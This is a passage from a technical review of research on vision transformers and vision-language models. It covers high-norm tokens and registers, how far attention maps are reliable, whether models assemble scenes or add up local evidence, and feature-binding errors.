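
### Patch tokens with very large norms

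DINOv2 did well on many tasks but badly with LOST, a method that, like TokenCut, finds objects without labels by comparing patches. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced the problem to a small group of patch tokens with unusually large norms (a vector's norm is its length). In the largest DINOv2 model, ViT-g, most patch tokens had norms below 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150. The original DINO had no such group.

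In DINOv2, these tokens appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after about a third of training. In ViT-g, they became distinct from other tokens around layer 15 of 40. They tended to appear at patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background. Overwriting such a patch loses little information, because the patches beside it contain nearly the same thing.

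To find out what the high-norm tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on one token at a time:

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token | Summary token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7% | 22.8% | not tested |
| Object class (ImageNet) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Model of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
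| Kind of place (SUN) | 37.7% | 78.5% | 78.6% |

A single high-norm token is usually enough to identify the exact model of a car, which is rarely true of an ordinary patch token, even though the high-norm token may well have started as a piece of road or sky. The high-norm tokens held less local detail. They contained less information about their own position, and a probe that tried to reconstruct the patch's pixels made larger errors with them.

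Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and use their tokens to "store, process and retrieve" information about the whole image. As a remedy, they added register tokens, which start as learned vectors, take part in attention at every layer, and are discarded at the end. With registers, the high-norm patch tokens vanished from DINOv2, from OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and from DeiT-III, which learns from labels. One register was enough to clean up DINOv2's attention maps, though they chose to use four. DINOv2's LOST score on VOC07 rose from 35.3% to 55.4%, while OpenCLIP's fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

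Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated these tests on more models. In the largest DINOv2, the gap on ImageNet was even clearer, with 68.3% for high-norm tokens and 50.0% for ordinary ones. But model size does not fully explain high-norm tokens, since a small OpenCLIP model had at least as many as a much larger one. In PVT, a transformer that lowers the resolution of its grid from stage to stage, ordinary tokens predicted the class better than high-norm tokens (69.3% against 63.5%). The division of labour that Darcet and colleagues described is common in plain vision transformers but differs in other designs.

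Baxevanakis and colleagues also report that some patches in DINOv2-Large attract a lot of attention without having a high norm. This may only be because they measured in the last layer. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) reports high-norm tokens in the same model, but their norms drop in that layer.

### A store whose location is arbitrary

Jiang and colleagues studied how the network produces these tokens. The MLP in each transformer layer has a few thousand neurons between its two weight matrices, and each neuron has an activation for every token. In a base-sized OpenCLIP model, high-norm tokens appeared after the MLP of layer 6. Fewer than ten of that layer's neurons were consistently very active on the token with the highest norm. These neurons were also active on the other high-norm tokens, but on hardly any of the remaining tokens.

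Jiang and colleagues took every neuron up to the layer where the high norms emerge and averaged its activation at the high-norm positions over many images. They kept the ten neurons with the highest averages and called them register neurons.

They then moved the high-norm tokens. For each register neuron, they took its highest activation on any token, set the neuron to that value at a token of their choice, and set it to zero everywhere else. The chosen token then had a high norm and received strong attention from the summary token. They could arrange the high-norm tokens in the shape of a heart. The same procedure with random neurons had no such effect, even when those neurons were given the register neurons' high activations.

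The high-norm token need not be an image patch. Jiang and colleagues appended an extra token filled with zeros and moved the activations that caused the high norms into it. The patches no longer had abnormal norms, and OpenCLIP's accuracy at classifying ImageNet images by comparing them with text stayed at 71.3%. In DINOv2-Large, a linear probe on the extra token predicted the ImageNet class with 84.5% accuracy, the same as a probe on the original high-norm tokens. Probes reached 73.3% on a central patch and 85.6% on the summary token. The extra token started with no information about the image, so its information about the class must have come through attention.

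These models concentrate an image's class information in a few high-norm tokens, which can be different tokens in the next image. A small, fixed set of neurons determines where the information goes, but not what it is. High-norm tokens appear where the image has little detail, so their positions don't show where in the scene the information came from. Moving such a token leaves accuracy unchanged, so its place in the grid can't be part of how the model represents the class. If the token records the layout of the scene, it must do so in the values of its vector.

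Moving a high-norm token onto a patch also destroys the information the patch token would have held. Jiang and colleagues used this against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on an object and CLIP classifies the object by the word. Placing high-norm tokens over the writing cut the attack's success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as covering the writing in the image itself (7.6%).

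### How much the summary token takes from the patches

People often read the summary token's last-layer attention map as a picture of what the model based its output on. This assumes that the final summary is a weighted average of patch features, with the map giving the weights. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested this assumption. In a model with registers, the attention output for the summary token is a sum of two parts:

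$$o = \underbrace{\sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i}_{\text{patch part}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j}_{\text{register part}}$$

An attention map over the image shows only the weights in the first sum. If the second sum dominates, the map can look sensible but explain very little.

Lappe and Giese first measured how the summary token's last-layer attention divides between patches and registers, using photographs from the COCO dataset and four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. In the small and base models (21 and 86 million parameters), most of the attention went to patches. The large and giant models (300 million and 1.1 billion) put more on the registers. In the giant model, the division varied widely between images, and for some, the patches received almost no attention.

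A large share of attention need not mean a large contribution, because the registers' value vectors might be short or might repeat what the patches provide. So Lappe and Giese set the last-layer attention to one kind of token to zero, which left a summary built only from the other kind. They compared this summary with the normal one using linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X contain the normal summaries of n images, one per row, and let Y contain the restricted ones, both after subtracting the average over images. Then

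$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\text{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\,\text{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ lists the similarity between each pair of images' vectors. CKA therefore measures how closely two sets of vectors match in the way they arrange the images. It is 1 if the two lists of similarities are proportional and 0 if they are uncorrelated.

Suppose, for example, that there are four photographs: a dog indoors, a dog outdoors, a cat indoors and a cat outdoors. The patch part of the summary is one coordinate, +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and the register part is another, +3 for indoors and −3 for outdoors. The full summary, which has both coordinates, has a CKA of 0.99 with the register part but only 0.11 with the patch part, although the patch part separates dogs from cats perfectly. A low score means that the patch part has little influence on how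 the summaries are arranged, not that the patches lack information.

In the small and base models, the summary built from patches alone matched the normal one almost perfectly. The match got worse as the models grew, and in the giant model the summary built from registers was closer to the normal one. Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on normal summaries, using one image per ImageNet class, and tested it on the restricted ones. In the two larger models, it did poorly on summaries built from patches alone. They conclude that these models do not extract class information from the patches at that stage. This conclusion is a little too strong, because the classifier was trained only on normal summaries and might fail on patch-only ones because they lie in a different part of the vector space.

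For one photograph, the giant model with registers produced a clean attention map, but the cosine similarity between the patch part and the whole attention output was −0.0092. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, so the map describes a component nearly at right angles to the output. Lappe and Giese note that most images are not necessarily so extreme.

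Removing the registers does not restore the summary token's link to the patches, because the token's final state can come mostly from its own residual stream instead. In the giant DINOv2 model without registers, the residual stream carried over much more from the previous layer than the patches added at the last one, and the summary token was already very similar to its final state one layer earlier. In the three smaller models, the summary token changed sharply at the last layer.

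The giant model still depends on the patches, because registers receive no pixels and everything they contain about an image came from patches in earlier layers. The results show that the model gathers much of its image-wide information before the last layer, which mostly passes it on. This is probably the best evidence for the view that large models concentrate such information in a few tokens.

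It also limits what we can learn from attention maps. In the small and base DINOv2 models, where Lappe and Giese found no mismatch, a last-layer map is a reasonable guide to what the summary token draws on, but in the giant model it is a poor one. Clean maps are also not always more accurate. When Jiang and colleagues turned the maps of DINOv2-Large into outlines of objects, the version with trained registers had a lower average overlap with the true outlines than the version without (33.9% against 38.3%), although it classified more of the pixels correctly.

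### Whether the contents depend on the image

If high-norm tokens store information about the scene, they must differ from scene to scene, and researchers disagreed about whether they do. As Lappe and Giese recount, Wang and colleagues argued in 2024 that they don't, partly because the high-norm tokens of different images are nearly identical by cosine similarity. But Darcet and colleagues had predicted an image's class from these tokens.

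Lappe and Giese found the same near-identity in registers. In the second-to-last layer of the giant model, one register always had by far the highest norm, and its average cosine similarity between pairs of images was 0.9989. But a few coordinates with enormous values dominated the vector, and such coordinates can keep the similarity high even when the others differ. For example, the vectors (100, 3.3, 0) and (100, 0, 3.3) share only their first coordinate, yet their cosine similarity is 10,000/10,010.89, or 0.9989.

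Before the attention step compares these vectors, a normalisation step scales down their huge coordinates. The key and value matrices can then give no weight to those coordinates and pick out others that vary with the image. A linear probe can do the same, which explains why Darcet and colleagues found class information where a cosine comparison showed none. High-norm tokens and registers thus combine a large part that is nearly the same for every image with a much smaller part that is specific to the image.

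### Whether the output depends on the contents

The model's accuracy depends heavily on the large constant part. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons of the base-sized OpenCLIP model to zero without moving their activations elsewhere, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave every attention head one extra key and one extra value, averaged over 1,000 images, and accuracy returned to 71.3%. These vectors were the same for every image, so they could not contain anything about a particular one, which suggests that the drop did not come from losing stored information about the image.

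The reason is probably that a head's attention weights always add up to 1, so the head has to assign weight even when no token has useful information. Suppose a token attends to two patches with scores of 0 and to a high-norm token with a score of 4. The high-norm token gets about 96% of the weight and each patch gets under 2%. Without the high-norm token, each patch gets 50%, about 28 times as much. If the high-norm token's value vector is small, its main effect is to keep the head's output small, and removing it gives the other tokens far more content from the patches than they normally receive.

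Register tokens raise the same problem. In a blog post, *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers*, Parodi and Segado (2026) reported that setting the registers to zero was devastating, and called them "load-bearing". They also found that replacing the registers with their average over many images left classification almost unchanged, and suggested that registers act as a scaffold for attention. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) added more controls in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, replacing the registers after every layer with zeros, averages, random noise of the same mean and variance, or the registers of other images. The results for the small models were as follows.

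| Registers replaced with | DINOv2: classification | DINOv2: segmentation | DINOv3: classification | DINOv3: segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (normal model) | 67.3% | 71.3% | 62.0% | 78.5% |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 61.7% | 25.4% | 47.6% |
| Averages | 67.0% | 71.6% | 62.1% | 78.6% |
| Noise | 67.0% | 71.5% | 62.0% | 78.6% |
| Registers of other images | 67.8% | 71.2% | 62.0% | 78.6% |

Only replacing the registers with zeros hurt performance much. Swapping in registers from other images is the most informative test, because it uses registers the model really produces but removes everything specific to the current image. The model needs register-like values, but on these tasks it hardly matters which image they come from. Base-sized models gave the same result.

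For comparison, Parodi and colleagues replaced the summary token with its average, and classification accuracy fell to 0.1%. They take this to show that the summary token's content, unlike the registers', is specific to the image. It surely is, but this result was guaranteed because the classifier reads only the summary token. A constant there produces the same answer for every image, and with 1,000 classes that answer is right 0.1% of the time.

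They also found that zeroing the summary token cut the small DINOv2 model's segmentation score from 70.8% to 33.7% without registers, but only from 71.3% to 70.7% with them. They infer that registers free the patches from relying on the summary token. That may be right, but the comparison is open to their own objection to zeroing, because the summary token may have absorbed the spare attention in the model without registers.

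For small and base models, this evidence counts strongly against registers being a scene store in the strong sense. Class information can be read from some registers, but the output doesn't depend on it. The giant model may differ. Lappe and Giese found that registers shape its final summary, and because CKA subtracts the average over images, any part of the registers' contribution that was the same for every image would have dropped out of the comparison. Swapping registers between images in the giant model would test this directly, but Parodi and colleagues experimented only on the two smaller sizes.

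### Why background patches take on this role

Registers remove the high norms, but Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* that the high norms are only a symptom. They scored each patch by its cosine similarity to the summary token and checked whether the highest-scoring patch lay inside a box around the main object. It did for 68.4% of images in a supervised convolutional network, where the average over all positions stood in for the summary token. In a supervised vision transformer, it did for only 42.7% of images without registers and 41.5% with them. The figure was also low, at 45.3%, in a DINO transformer, which has no high-norm tokens.

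Shi and colleagues argue that training rewards the summary token for matching a label or caption, without indicating which patches the label refers to. Most patches in a typical photograph are background. Attention lets information about the object spread into those patches, and the summary token can then collect it from there, a process they call lazy aggregation.

Two experiments support the account. Limiting attention to small windows in every layer raised the share of images whose top patch lay on the object from 50.1% to 59.8%, but lowered classification accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. Larger patches, which reduce the proportion of background tokens, raised the share from 44% to 52% and also lowered accuracy. The bias towards the background appeared early in training, whereas Darcet and colleagues saw high norms in DINOv2 only after a third of training.

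Shi and colleagues say that background patches serve as "shortcuts". This could mean that a model uses the background as evidence, for instance by recognising a boat from the water around it, or that it stores information about the boat in background tokens. Their masking experiment favours the second reading. Accuracy did not fall when they removed the highest-scoring half of the patches from the input image, so the model evidently did not need those pixels as evidence. Accuracy dropped steeply when they removed the lowest-scoring patches, which included much of the object.

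If this is right, it complicates the view that large models gather the scene into a few tokens. The patches that resemble the summary can make up much of the background, so the arrangement would be closer to many partial copies than to one compact store.

Shi and colleagues propose a remedy that changes how the model forms its summary. For each coordinate, they average only the patches whose value changes least when a smoothing filter runs along the patch's vector. The order of the coordinates has no obvious meaning, so it is unclear why this should pick out objects, although a model trained with the filter can adapt to it. The choice of filter may not matter much. In a model trained on images and captions, the segmentation score on VOC was 10.7% with ordinary attention, 71.9% when the summary took the largest value of each coordinate, and 75.9% with the filter. Accuracy on ImageNet was 55.8%,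 53.1% and 56.2%, respectively. The filtered models also no longer had high-norm tokens. A model can therefore classify just as well without storing image-wide information in the background, which suggests that models store it there because of how they usually form the summary.

Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, attribute part of the problem to a standard transformer's use of the same weights for the summary token and the patches, although the summary token has to describe the whole image and each patch its own region. They found that the normalisation step before attention already separates the two. It brings the cosine similarity between the summary token and the patches close to zero or makes it negative, while the patches remain similar to one another. It can do this because some coordinates are large only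 in the summary token and others only in the patches, so one learned scale per coordinate affects the two differently.

They then gave the two kinds of token separate weights. Separate normalisation alone, which added 0.05% to the parameters of a large DINOv2 model, raised its average segmentation score from 64.5% to 65.6% and reduced its errors in estimating depth. Classification fell slightly, from 85.4% to 85.1%. Adding separate query, key and value matrices in the early layers brought the segmentation gain to more than 2 points, with about 8% more parameters and no extra computation. These models already had a remedy for high norms, an attention bias in place of registers, so the improvement was in addition to any from that remedy. The result fits the idea that local and image-wide information interfere with each other when they share weights, but it doesn't show that either kind of token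 contains a whole scene.

### What counted as global information

In most of these experiments, "global information" means the class of the image. Darcet and colleagues, Baxevanakis and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues all trained classifiers on single tokens, and the labels were objects, species, vehicle models, textures or kinds of place. The results on kinds of place don't show that a token represents the whole scene, because it can record that a photograph shows a kitchen without recording whether there is a table or where it is.

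CKA goes beyond class labels because it compares the whole arrangement of images in the vector space. But it compares one summary with another, so the two can match perfectly even if neither contains the scene's layout.

Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, looked more directly at what registers contain by training a decoder to rebuild images from the four registers of a base-sized DINOv2 model, without any patch tokens. The rebuilt images had roughly the right colours and textures, such as those of grass or clouds, but had lost much of the objects and spatial detail.

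Their probe results are consistent with this. A linear readout could predict 57% of the variance in average colour from the full set of patch tokens, and 66% from the patch tokens and registers together. Adding the registers did not improve predictions of broad spatial variation in colour, such as a bright top and a dark bottom.

Drexlin and colleagues also trained a decoder on patches and registers together, then swapped only the registers. When the new registers came from a recoloured copy of the same image, the output's average colour moved about halfway towards the copy's. When they came from a different scene, the output's brightness moved towards that scene's in 19 of 20 cases. The trained decoder therefore uses registers for overall appearance, but the experiment doesn't show whether DINOv2 itself does. The swaps by Parodi and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 hardly needs to do so for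 classification or segmentation.

Some newer models are trained to store more information in their registers. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), which processes several images together, uses registers to exchange information between the images and keeps them for later tasks. In the single-image models, however, the registers seem to contain mostly the image's class and general look.

A red square above a blue circle could have the same class and general look as the reverse arrangement. Huang and colleagues found information in the summary token about which colour goes with which shape, but the studies of high-norm tokens and registers did not test whether those tokens hold this information, the number of objects or their arrangement. The swaps exchanged registers between unrelated images, or between an image and a recoloured copy. Swapping registers between two pictures of the same objects in different places,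 then asking the model where one object is, would show whether it relies on these tokens for the layout of a scene.

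## The view that models use local evidence and never assemble a scene

A network may not need to represent the scene in a photograph to name its main object, because a bit of fur or a row of typewriter keys is often enough to identify it. Sceptics argue that vision models mostly add up such local clues. If so, neither the patch tokens together nor any small group of tokens would hold a scene. The argument was first made about convolutional networks, and it is strongest for the older ones.

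### Adding up evidence from small patches

Before deep learning, many image classifiers sorted small image features into a vocabulary of "visual words", counted how often each word occurred, and ignored where in the image it occurred. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a deep network with the same restriction. Their BagNet is a version of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with 1-by-1 filters in place of most of the 3-by-3 ones. A 1-by-1 filter takes in no neighbouring positions, so receptive fields stop growing at 9, 17 or 33 pixels, depending on the version, in an image 224 pixels wide.

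For each small patch $p_i$, the network computes a vector $f(p_i)$ of 2,048 numbers, and a linear classifier turns this vector into evidence for each class. The score for class k is the average over all N patches:

$$s_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_k \cdot f(p_i)$$

The order of the terms makes no difference, so the network cannot use the arrangement of the patches. An image of five loose wheels would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real bicycle, which has two.

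Brendel and Bethge trained BagNets on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A BagNet using 17-pixel patches had the right class among its top five guesses for 80.5% of images, about as good as AlexNet, an early deep network. With 33-pixel patches the figure was 87.6%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the camera.

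This shows that local evidence is enough to do well on ImageNet, but other networks might use more than that, so Brendel and Bethge also tested ordinary networks. When they scrambled images with an algorithm that roughly preserves local features but destroys the overall shape, the accuracy of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also masked several separate regions of an image. In a BagNet, masking distant regions together changes the score by exactly the sum of the changes from masking each one alone. This was nearly true of VGG-16 when the regions were more than about 30 pixels apart.

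The deeper networks were also more accurate. Their scores depended more on combinations of distant regions, and the scrambling algorithm did not work on these networks.

### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether people and networks classify images by shape or by texture when the two conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface appearance of another, to make pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape for people, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16 and 42.9% for AlexNet.

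Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time. They also trained BagNets on both the original and the repainted images, and their ImageNet figures are slightly lower than Brendel and Bethge's. The table shows how often the right class was among the top five guesses.

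| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on repainted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

The BagNets did much worse on the repainted images, while ResNet-50 did fairly well. A convolutional network can therefore learn to use larger structures when its training data require it, but ordinary ImageNet mostly doesn't.

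Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the test with conflicting cues was unfair. Style transfer covered the background as well as the object with the second texture, and it carried over bits of local shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured the remaining accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images. They cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, and smoothed surfaces to reduce texture.

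| | Shuffled 3-by-3 grid | Shuffled 6-by-6 grid | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% |

They conclude that older convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and that modern training reduces this reliance. This corrects the claim about texture, but local shape is still local evidence, so the sceptical view is largely unaffected. Doing well on shuffled pieces isn't evidence of holistic vision either, because a network that ignored how the pieces were arranged would lose little from shuffling if the pieces were larger than the features it used. People also kept 97% of their accuracy with the 3-by-3 grid, so the task evidently doesn't require the whole shape.

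### The same pieces arranged as two objects

A better test would use images that differ only in how their pieces are arranged. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal or object in one arrangement and a different one in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A model scores only if it recognises both images. Guessing among the nine categories would get both right about 1% of the time.

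The BagNets scored between 1% and 6%, and ResNet-50 scored 17%. A vision transformer trained on labels reached 24%, DINOv2-Base 61%, and the best models trained on images with text, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, 78%. The transformer trained on labels and a SigLIP model of the same size were about equally accurate on ImageNet (76% and 75%), so the difference would not have been visible from their ImageNet accuracy. Training on repainted images, which had greatly raised the preference for shape, had little or no effect on this score.

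Doshi and colleagues also restricted attention in DINOv2-Base. The score dropped sharply when they let patches in a middle layer attend only to others within one or two steps, but hardly changed when they allowed only more distant connections. This is good evidence that some newer models depend on combining distant parts of an image. The claim that vision models only add up local evidence is therefore wrong about these models, at least for recognising a single object. The test doesn't show whether they represent how several objects are arranged.

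### How far the grouping of patches reaches

A more recent form of the sceptical argument accepts that transformers group patches into objects, but holds that the grouping is mostly local. Most same-object pairs are close together, so a same-object probe can do well overall even if it fails on distant pairs. Singal tested this on DINOv2-Large and DINOv3-Large by training probes on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs. Singal then took only the same-object pairs, sorted them by distance, and compared objects of similar size. The probability that the probe assigned a pair to the same object fell with distance d, roughly as

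$$P(d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

Here c is a floor that doesn't depend on distance, a is the height of the distance-dependent part at d = 0, and λ is the length scale over which that part shrinks. On COCO photographs with DINOv3, the best fit had a λ of about 5.5 patches and a c of about 0.43. The measured probability was 0.69 for the nearest pairs and 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart.

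The distance-dependent part falls to 1/e, or about 0.37, of its previous value over each length scale. The last column below uses a = 0.35, which roughly reproduces the measured values.

| Distance | Distance-dependent part remaining | Probability of "same object" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.78 |
| 5.5 patches (one length scale) | 37% | 0.56 |
| 11 patches (two) | 14% | 0.48 |
| 16.5 patches (three) | 5% | 0.45 |

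The distance between patches seems to matter more than object size. On ADE20K with DINOv3, the closest pairs scored 0.74 in all four size bands, while pairs 10 to 15 patches apart scored between 0.54 and 0.59. Large objects contain more distant pairs, and the probe correctly grouped only 61.6% of same-object pairs on objects of 64 patches or more, compared with 97.5% on objects of 2 to 4 patches. These percentages leave out pairs from different objects, so a probe that always answered "same" would score 100%. The drop from small to large objects is therefore more informative than either percentage alone.

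Singal repeated the measurement with a full quadratic probe, a diagonal quadratic probe and a small neural network. The probability fell with distance with all three probes. The drop from near to far pairs was 0.19, 0.33 and 0.44 respectively in DINOv3, and 0.44, 0.32 and 0.36 in DINOv2. Singal concludes that the decline is a property of the representation, though its size depends on the probe.

Another possible explanation is that all three probes could have learned to use distance as a clue, since patch tokens contain information about position. The probes' agreement would not rule this out, but training them on pairs matched for distance would.

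### Whether the floor represents objects

One could reply to Singal that the floor shows grouping beyond proximity. If the network linked only neighbouring patches, the probability for distant pairs should fall to whatever the probe gives unrelated patches. Singal agrees that proximity can't explain the floor, but argues that the floor depends on the object's class rather than on the individual object. The two ends of a long sofa would then match because both are sofa, and either end would also match another sofa across the room.

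The main evidence is that the probe was less likely to separate two objects of the same class than two of different classes, by 13.5 percentage points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. The gap was 12.6 points after matching pairs for distance and 13.1 after matching for object size. Objects of the same class also look alike, so Singal repeated the comparison using a simple threshold on the cosine similarity between patches instead of the probe. The gaps were then only 4.8 and 6.0 points, so similarity between the vectors accounts for less than half of the effect.

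A floor of 0.43 indicates grouping only if distant patches from different objects score clearly lower, because a probe trained on equal numbers of both kinds of pair should give a probability of about 0.5 to a pair it has no information about. The overall gap between classes doesn't show that the floor reflects only class. Showing that would also require finding that distant patches from two different sofas score as high as distant patches from the same sofa.

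Some of Singal's other results fit the account poorly. On COCO, the same-class gap was 10.5 points overall but 27.8 points for objects of fewer than 24 patches. Confusion caused by the floor should persist on large objects. In DINOv2, the gap was largest halfway up the network, at 13.5 points, and smallest at the last layer, at 4.0 points. Li and colleagues had found the opposite in their constructed images, where identical cars merged towards the top of the network.

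The depth results cover only four layers in each model, and Singal calls them preliminary. The comparison with other models is even more limited, with one layer and one probe per model. CLIP showed a similar decline (λ about 7.6 and c about 0.42). In a masked autoencoder, the same-object signal was too close to chance to show a decline, though testing a single layer could easily miss a weak signal in another.

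Even short links between patches could hold an object together. If a train covers 30 patches from end to end, its two ends may not match directly, but each part matches the next, so a process that followed these links could recover the whole train. Contour tracing works this way. However, one wrong link between touching objects would merge them, and Singal's results don't show whether DINOv2 or DINOv3 follows chains of links. A limited range is therefore a problem for the idea that every patch records which object it belongs to, but less so for the idea that the patches jointly determine the objects.

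### Models that mix up features

If models never combined features into objects, they should make errors like those Treisman found in people. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024), Campbell, Rane and colleagues looked for such errors in GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. These vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text.

In one task, the models had to detect a target among other objects. When colour alone identified the target, as with a green circle among red ones, accuracy was perfect however many objects there were. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number of objects grew towards 50. The pattern was the same in the 3D version, where the target was a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes.

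Models' errors depend on how objects share features, as well as on how many objects there are. Campbell and colleagues counted "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A red square, a red circle and a blue circle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features might report a blue square. Asked to list every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects, the models made more errors when there were more triplets. Splitting up the image improved accuracy. GPT-4v listed all the features in a puzzle correctly 85% of the time when three pairs of objects shared an image, and 100% of the time when each pair had its own.

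Campbell and colleagues argue that these errors imply the models reuse the same codes for colour and shape across objects, because a model with a distinct code for every combination would have no separate features to mix up. This seems plausible, and it means the errors are evidence that the models don't bind features reliably, but not that they represent only disconnected fragments.

These four models are now old, and results on such tests have since changed a great deal. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, asked models to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o and o4-mini were at or near chance (50% and 54%), while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored 98%. When all the letters were black, so that only the arrangement of strokes distinguished a T from an L, Claude made no errors and GPT-5.5 scored at least 96% at every display size.

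GPT-5.5 generated more reasoning text as the displays grew, which could mean it checked the letters one by one. But Claude typically generated only a few tokens, so a model doesn't have to write out its search. Claude was right only 51 times out of 100 when ruling out a tilted bar among vertical ones, but that task involves a single feature, so the failure isn't a mix-up between objects. Wick used only 25 images per condition, and none had more than 32 letters.

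Smaller models have had more trouble. In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) tested three inexpensive Gemini and Gemma models from 2025, without reasoning, on displays of up to 256 objects. Error rates stayed below 5% when the target had a unique colour, but reached 40% to 50% on the hardest combinations. The models often gave nearly the same answer whether or not the target was there, so an error rate near 50% means they no longer distinguished the two cases.

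Errors also persist when models are shown photographs. In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models about rows of three to six similar objects, such as parked cars of different colours, and counted a wrong answer as a swap if it was true of another object in the row. Swaps made up 34.0% of all answers from the older open model LLaVA-1.5, 9.3% of those from Qwen3-VL-Plus and 5.8% of those from Gemini-3.5-Flash.

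About 80% of the swaps came from the object next to the correct one, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that neighbouring representations compete. But most of their rows had only three objects, and in a row of three, two thirds of all possible swaps are between neighbours. Across their whole set, random swaps would involve neighbours about 60% of the time. The observed rate is modestly higher than that, and some of the difference may come from models that matched colours to cars correctly but picked the wrong car as "second from the left".

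The strongest models that Wick tested thus had little trouble with combinations of colour and shape in displays of moderate size. This weakens the sceptics' behavioural case, but doesn't show that those models assemble a scene. A model can find a red T if one patch token, or a few neighbouring ones, represent a red T.

### Failing a task without lacking the information

A model can also fail such tests even when its vision network has the information. The later steps that turn patch tokens into an answer, such as averaging the tokens or selecting some of them, can go wrong.

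Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, show how much the readout matters. They trained classifiers on a frozen SigLIP vision network to name the colour and shape of one small target among 10 to 50 other objects. They then swapped features between the target and another object, without changing the overall counts of colours and shapes, and counted a classifier as correct only if it answered correctly for both versions. Chance accuracy was 2.8%.

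A classifier given the average of all patch tokens scored 3.5%, and one given the network's summary vector scored 3.2%. A third classifier, an attention probe with a single learned query, scored 93.5%. When the researchers supplied the target's location, the score was 99.3%. All the classifiers scored at least 99.6% when the target appeared alone.

Averaging explains most of this. If changing the target affects M of N patch tokens, the average moves by M/N of the typical change in those tokens. For 4 of SigLIP's 729 patches, that is about 0.5%. The other objects make the average vary much more from image to image. Someone who tested only the average or the summary vector would have concluded that SigLIP could not bind colour to shape in a crowded image.

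In complete vision-language models, errors can also arise when the language part selects visual information. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, traced binding errors to failures in a mechanism that tracks objects by position. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, found that the attention of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, went mostly to objects that shared a feature with the target. They then trained the model to write down each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering. Its attention shifted towards the target, and it could count 11 to 15 objects after training on at most 10. A version trained to answer directly dropped to 0% accuracy on the larger counts. This suggests that selection was a large part of the problem, but the training changed the model's weights, so it may also have improved the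 visual representations.

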